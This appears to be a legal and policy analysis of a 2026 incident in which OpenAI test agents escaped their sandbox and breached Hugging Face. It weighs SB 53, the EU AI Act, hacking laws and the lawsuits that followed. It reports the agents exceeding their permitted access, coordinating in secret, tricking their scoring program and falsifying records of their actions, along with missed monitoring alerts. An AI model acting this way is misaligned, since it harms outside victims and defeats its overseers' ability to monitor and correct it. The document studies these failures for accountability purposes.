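Another clause in SB 53 could let voluntary federal agreements displace some of the state's binding rules. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a lab signed a testing contract with CAISI that barred it from disclosing certain results, it could argue that it no longer had to summarise those results in its public report. The clause sensibly spares companies from having to choose between breaking a state law and revealing military secrets. But the public may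 never see the terms of such an agreement, and it can override part of a state law without a vote in Congress.

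## Which rules and promises applied to the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack software. Agents running on the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face, and it told the public the next day. Hugging Face published a technical account before the end of the month. OpenAI's report came out on 26 August, as did METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research.

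One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, although the agents used a version with fewer safeguards. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. This matters because many AI safety rules apply only once a company releases a model, or only after somebody dies or is seriously harmed.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" danger level, but requires them during development only at the next level, "Critical". A prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell therefore needed safeguards only if the company itself rated it Critical. In the 2023 White House commitments, OpenAI had also promised to share information about dangers with governments and other companies, but with no deadline.

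OpenAI shared information quickly once it knew what had happened, but it had missed earlier chances to find out. Its report describes several:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it.
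- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. METR's team did not check that claim, because its work did not cover OpenAI's report.

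It is hard to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise here. The company is now adding a procedure to its incident plan for when staff must escalate signs of a misbehaving model and who can stop a test. If it had published such a procedure in May, the on-call team could have followed it on 27 June, and outsiders could have checked whether the team did so.

Some of OpenAI's promises were already enforceable. OpenAI needed approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure in 2025, which let him obtain a binding agreement that included security commitments. One was an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. The White House had no similar approval to withhold in 2023.

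### Whether the EU's incident duty covers a model under test

It is unclear whether the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office covered the breach.

The main argument against applying the Act is that it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The prototype never went on the market, so OpenAI could argue that no part of the Act applied to its conduct during a test.

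One reply is that the duties on systemic risk expressly include risks that come from developing a model, which would mean little if the duties began only at release. Another is that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. On that reading, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards is still GPT-5.6 Sol, and the duty would apply if OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU. The prototype might also count as the same model if OpenAI built it from the same run.

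The harm might also have been too small to count as a serious incident under the Act, which defines one by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face lost control of some servers and credentials, but it found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is easier to apply because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives signatories five days to make a first report. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 25 July.

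KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear whether these included the AI Office. The Commission could not penalise a late report at the time, since its enforcement powers began on 2 August. More than 30 companies had received information requests by October, too much of the industry for the requests to look like an investigation of this breach.

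### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a "critical safety incident", so OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California's Office of Emergency Services if the hack qualified. But Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

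The breach did not cause the kind of harm that three of the law's four categories require. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law.

KQED reads this exemption as covering the test OpenAI was running. That reading is open to challenge because OpenAI designed the test to make models hack, not to make them deceive OpenAI. METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications. Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published these findings.

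The state still has the better argument. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale and aimed at fooling the program that scored the agents' test rather than at permanently escaping human control. But the law also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the causes of catastrophic risk, so a court could reasonably disagree. The emergency office has not changed its position. It told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

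State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the breach. Its text supports his view, because the bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure gave the public far more information than a report under SB 53 would have. The state's page for filing these reports, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, describes them as confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The state will publish only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027.

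Bonta could also seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI's handling of the warnings breached its safety framework. Such cases are hard for outsiders to follow. When a watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI denied it, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois, who wrote the existing laws, meanwhile called on the leading companies to agree on a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact. Neither OpenAI nor the legislators seem to have regarded voluntary commitments and binding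 law as replacements for each other.

### Whether OpenAI broke the law on hacking

The case would be fairly simple if a person had done what the agents did. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking.

Both laws are hard to apply here because the federal Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and California's equivalent punishes those who do so knowingly. OpenAI says it did not intend what happened, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. METR found agents that joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned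 task. But a prosecutor would normally have to prove what a person at OpenAI knew or intended, and running a test carelessly is not the same as intending a break-in.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST seeks a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and to change how the company develops AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face has not joined the lawsuit, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit".

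LASST claims that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law, but the agents didn't hack LASST. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and argues that it had to spend staff time and money on the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's supreme court held that an organisation can sue under that law if it spent resources responding to a threat to its existing mission, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit itself. LASST would still have to show that an unintended break-in by an agent was unlawful or unfair.

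| Rule or promise | Did it apply? | Who had to be told, and by when? | Who could compel evidence? | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Depends on how OpenAI rated its own models | Nobody outside OpenAI | California's attorney general, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks | OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models |
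| White House commitments of 2023 | Yes, in general terms | Governments and other companies; no deadline | Nobody | Public disclosure on 21 July and a technical report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | **Contested**: the prototype was unreleased and the harm may have been too small | The AI Office, without undue delay; within five days under the Code | The Commission, since 2 August | Information requests across the industry, with no clear link to the breach |
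| SB 53's incident report | No, according to the state; **contested** because agents falsified records | The Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | California's attorney general | No report required; OpenAI asked for a stronger law |
| Federal and state hacking laws | **Contested**: OpenAI denies intent | Nobody | Prosecutors, or a court in a civil case | Hugging Face's report to law enforcement; LASST's lawsuit |
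| California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws | **Contested** in court | Nobody | The attorney general, by subpoena | The state's lawsuit of 16 November |

None of these rules or promises clearly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. OpenAI did so anyway, on the day it discovered the link.

### What the invited investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood for two days at the end of July, and twice more in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. No law required it to give them access. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used free computing credits that it values at about $400,000.

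The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it, rather than looking for solutions to their test, as Hugging Face's investigators had first believed. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating.

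This is useful to a regulator because it suggests specific precautions, such as checking for impossible tasks before a test and stopping agents from sharing a service they can write to. A prosecutor could have subpoenaed the same transcripts, but would probably have got them later and would have needed experts to interpret them.

OpenAI limited the team's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. It also excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes and the agents' later attack on its internal systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR writes that any removal important to its conclusions is disclosed in the report.

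The report therefore can't establish what OpenAI knew and when, which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local was still an open question. METR also discloses that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, a concern a state attorney general would not have. This worry affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

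METR has since called for deeper investigations of why agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI voluntarily gave researchers some of this access in August.

### What California's investigation added

OpenAI provided less information when asked without a subpoena. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail". A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the coalition's view that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's report describes the prototype as internal-only, which could matter under any law whose requirements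 depend on whether a model was released.

Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in October. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He did not bring either claim directly under SB 53.

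Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public.

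The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, and nobody has separately confirmed each case. A case might be an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

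Even so, the gap between 27 and 80 is the clearest sign of what an official investigation can add. OpenAI's and METR's reports covered one incident in detail but gave very little information about how many others there were. Whether OpenAI volunteered the number or gave it in response to the subpoena, the official who received it could have compelled an answer.

The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. In its August report, OpenAI said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If the allegation is true, the company missed this target less than four weeks after publishing it.

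The state wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests models, and it wants the company to give up any profits from unlawful practices. The civil penalties would be small by comparison. At $2,500 per violation for each defendant, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total if a court counted each incident as one violation. A court could instead count, for example, each misleading statement as a violation. The order is the more important request because it could legally require OpenAI to follow safety measures it adopted voluntarily.

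A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is also examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. That inquiry isn't a response to the breach, since it reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed it.

### When the victim does not know

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. When OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and quickly realised they were investigating the same attack. Other organisations have had to wait longer to learn about an intrusion.

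California's complaint says that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The access involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was notified only months later, whereas Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after its break-in began. In another case, agents hijacked a German website in May, and a Reuters report connected OpenAI with it only months later.

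A shorter reporting deadline would not necessarily have helped the Australian government. SB 53's 15-day period and the Code's five-day period both start when the company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. If a lab doesn't search its records for signs that an agent got out, neither period begins. It would be more useful to require labs to monitor agents during tests and to tell the owner of any system they enter, even if nobody is harmed. OpenAI said in October that it was reviewing its models' activity more broadly and had notified affected organisations, but it decided for itself when to start that review and how far back to look.

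### How voluntary evidence became evidence in court

The voluntary investigation is now helping LASST and California in their lawsuits against OpenAI. Both lawsuits allege that about 700 agents took part in the attack, the figure METR and Redwood published in their report. Without that report, the plaintiffs would have had to establish the scale of the attack through subpoenas and court orders, which could have taken much longer.

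This could make other labs less willing to invite investigators. Suppose a lab discovers that its agents have broken into a company that hasn't noticed. Publishing a full account would expose the lab to lawsuits, and SB 53 may not require it to report the incident, so its lawyers would probably advise it to disclose as little as possible. OpenAI had less choice in July because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the attacker.

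A clear legal duty to report such break-ins would change that calculation, because a company would then face a penalty for staying silent. The company whose agents caused a breach would no longer decide whether outsiders hear about it. But a reporting duty would not replace the six days that three specialists spent reading the agents' reasoning. Neither California's emergency office nor the EU's AI Office had arranged that review.
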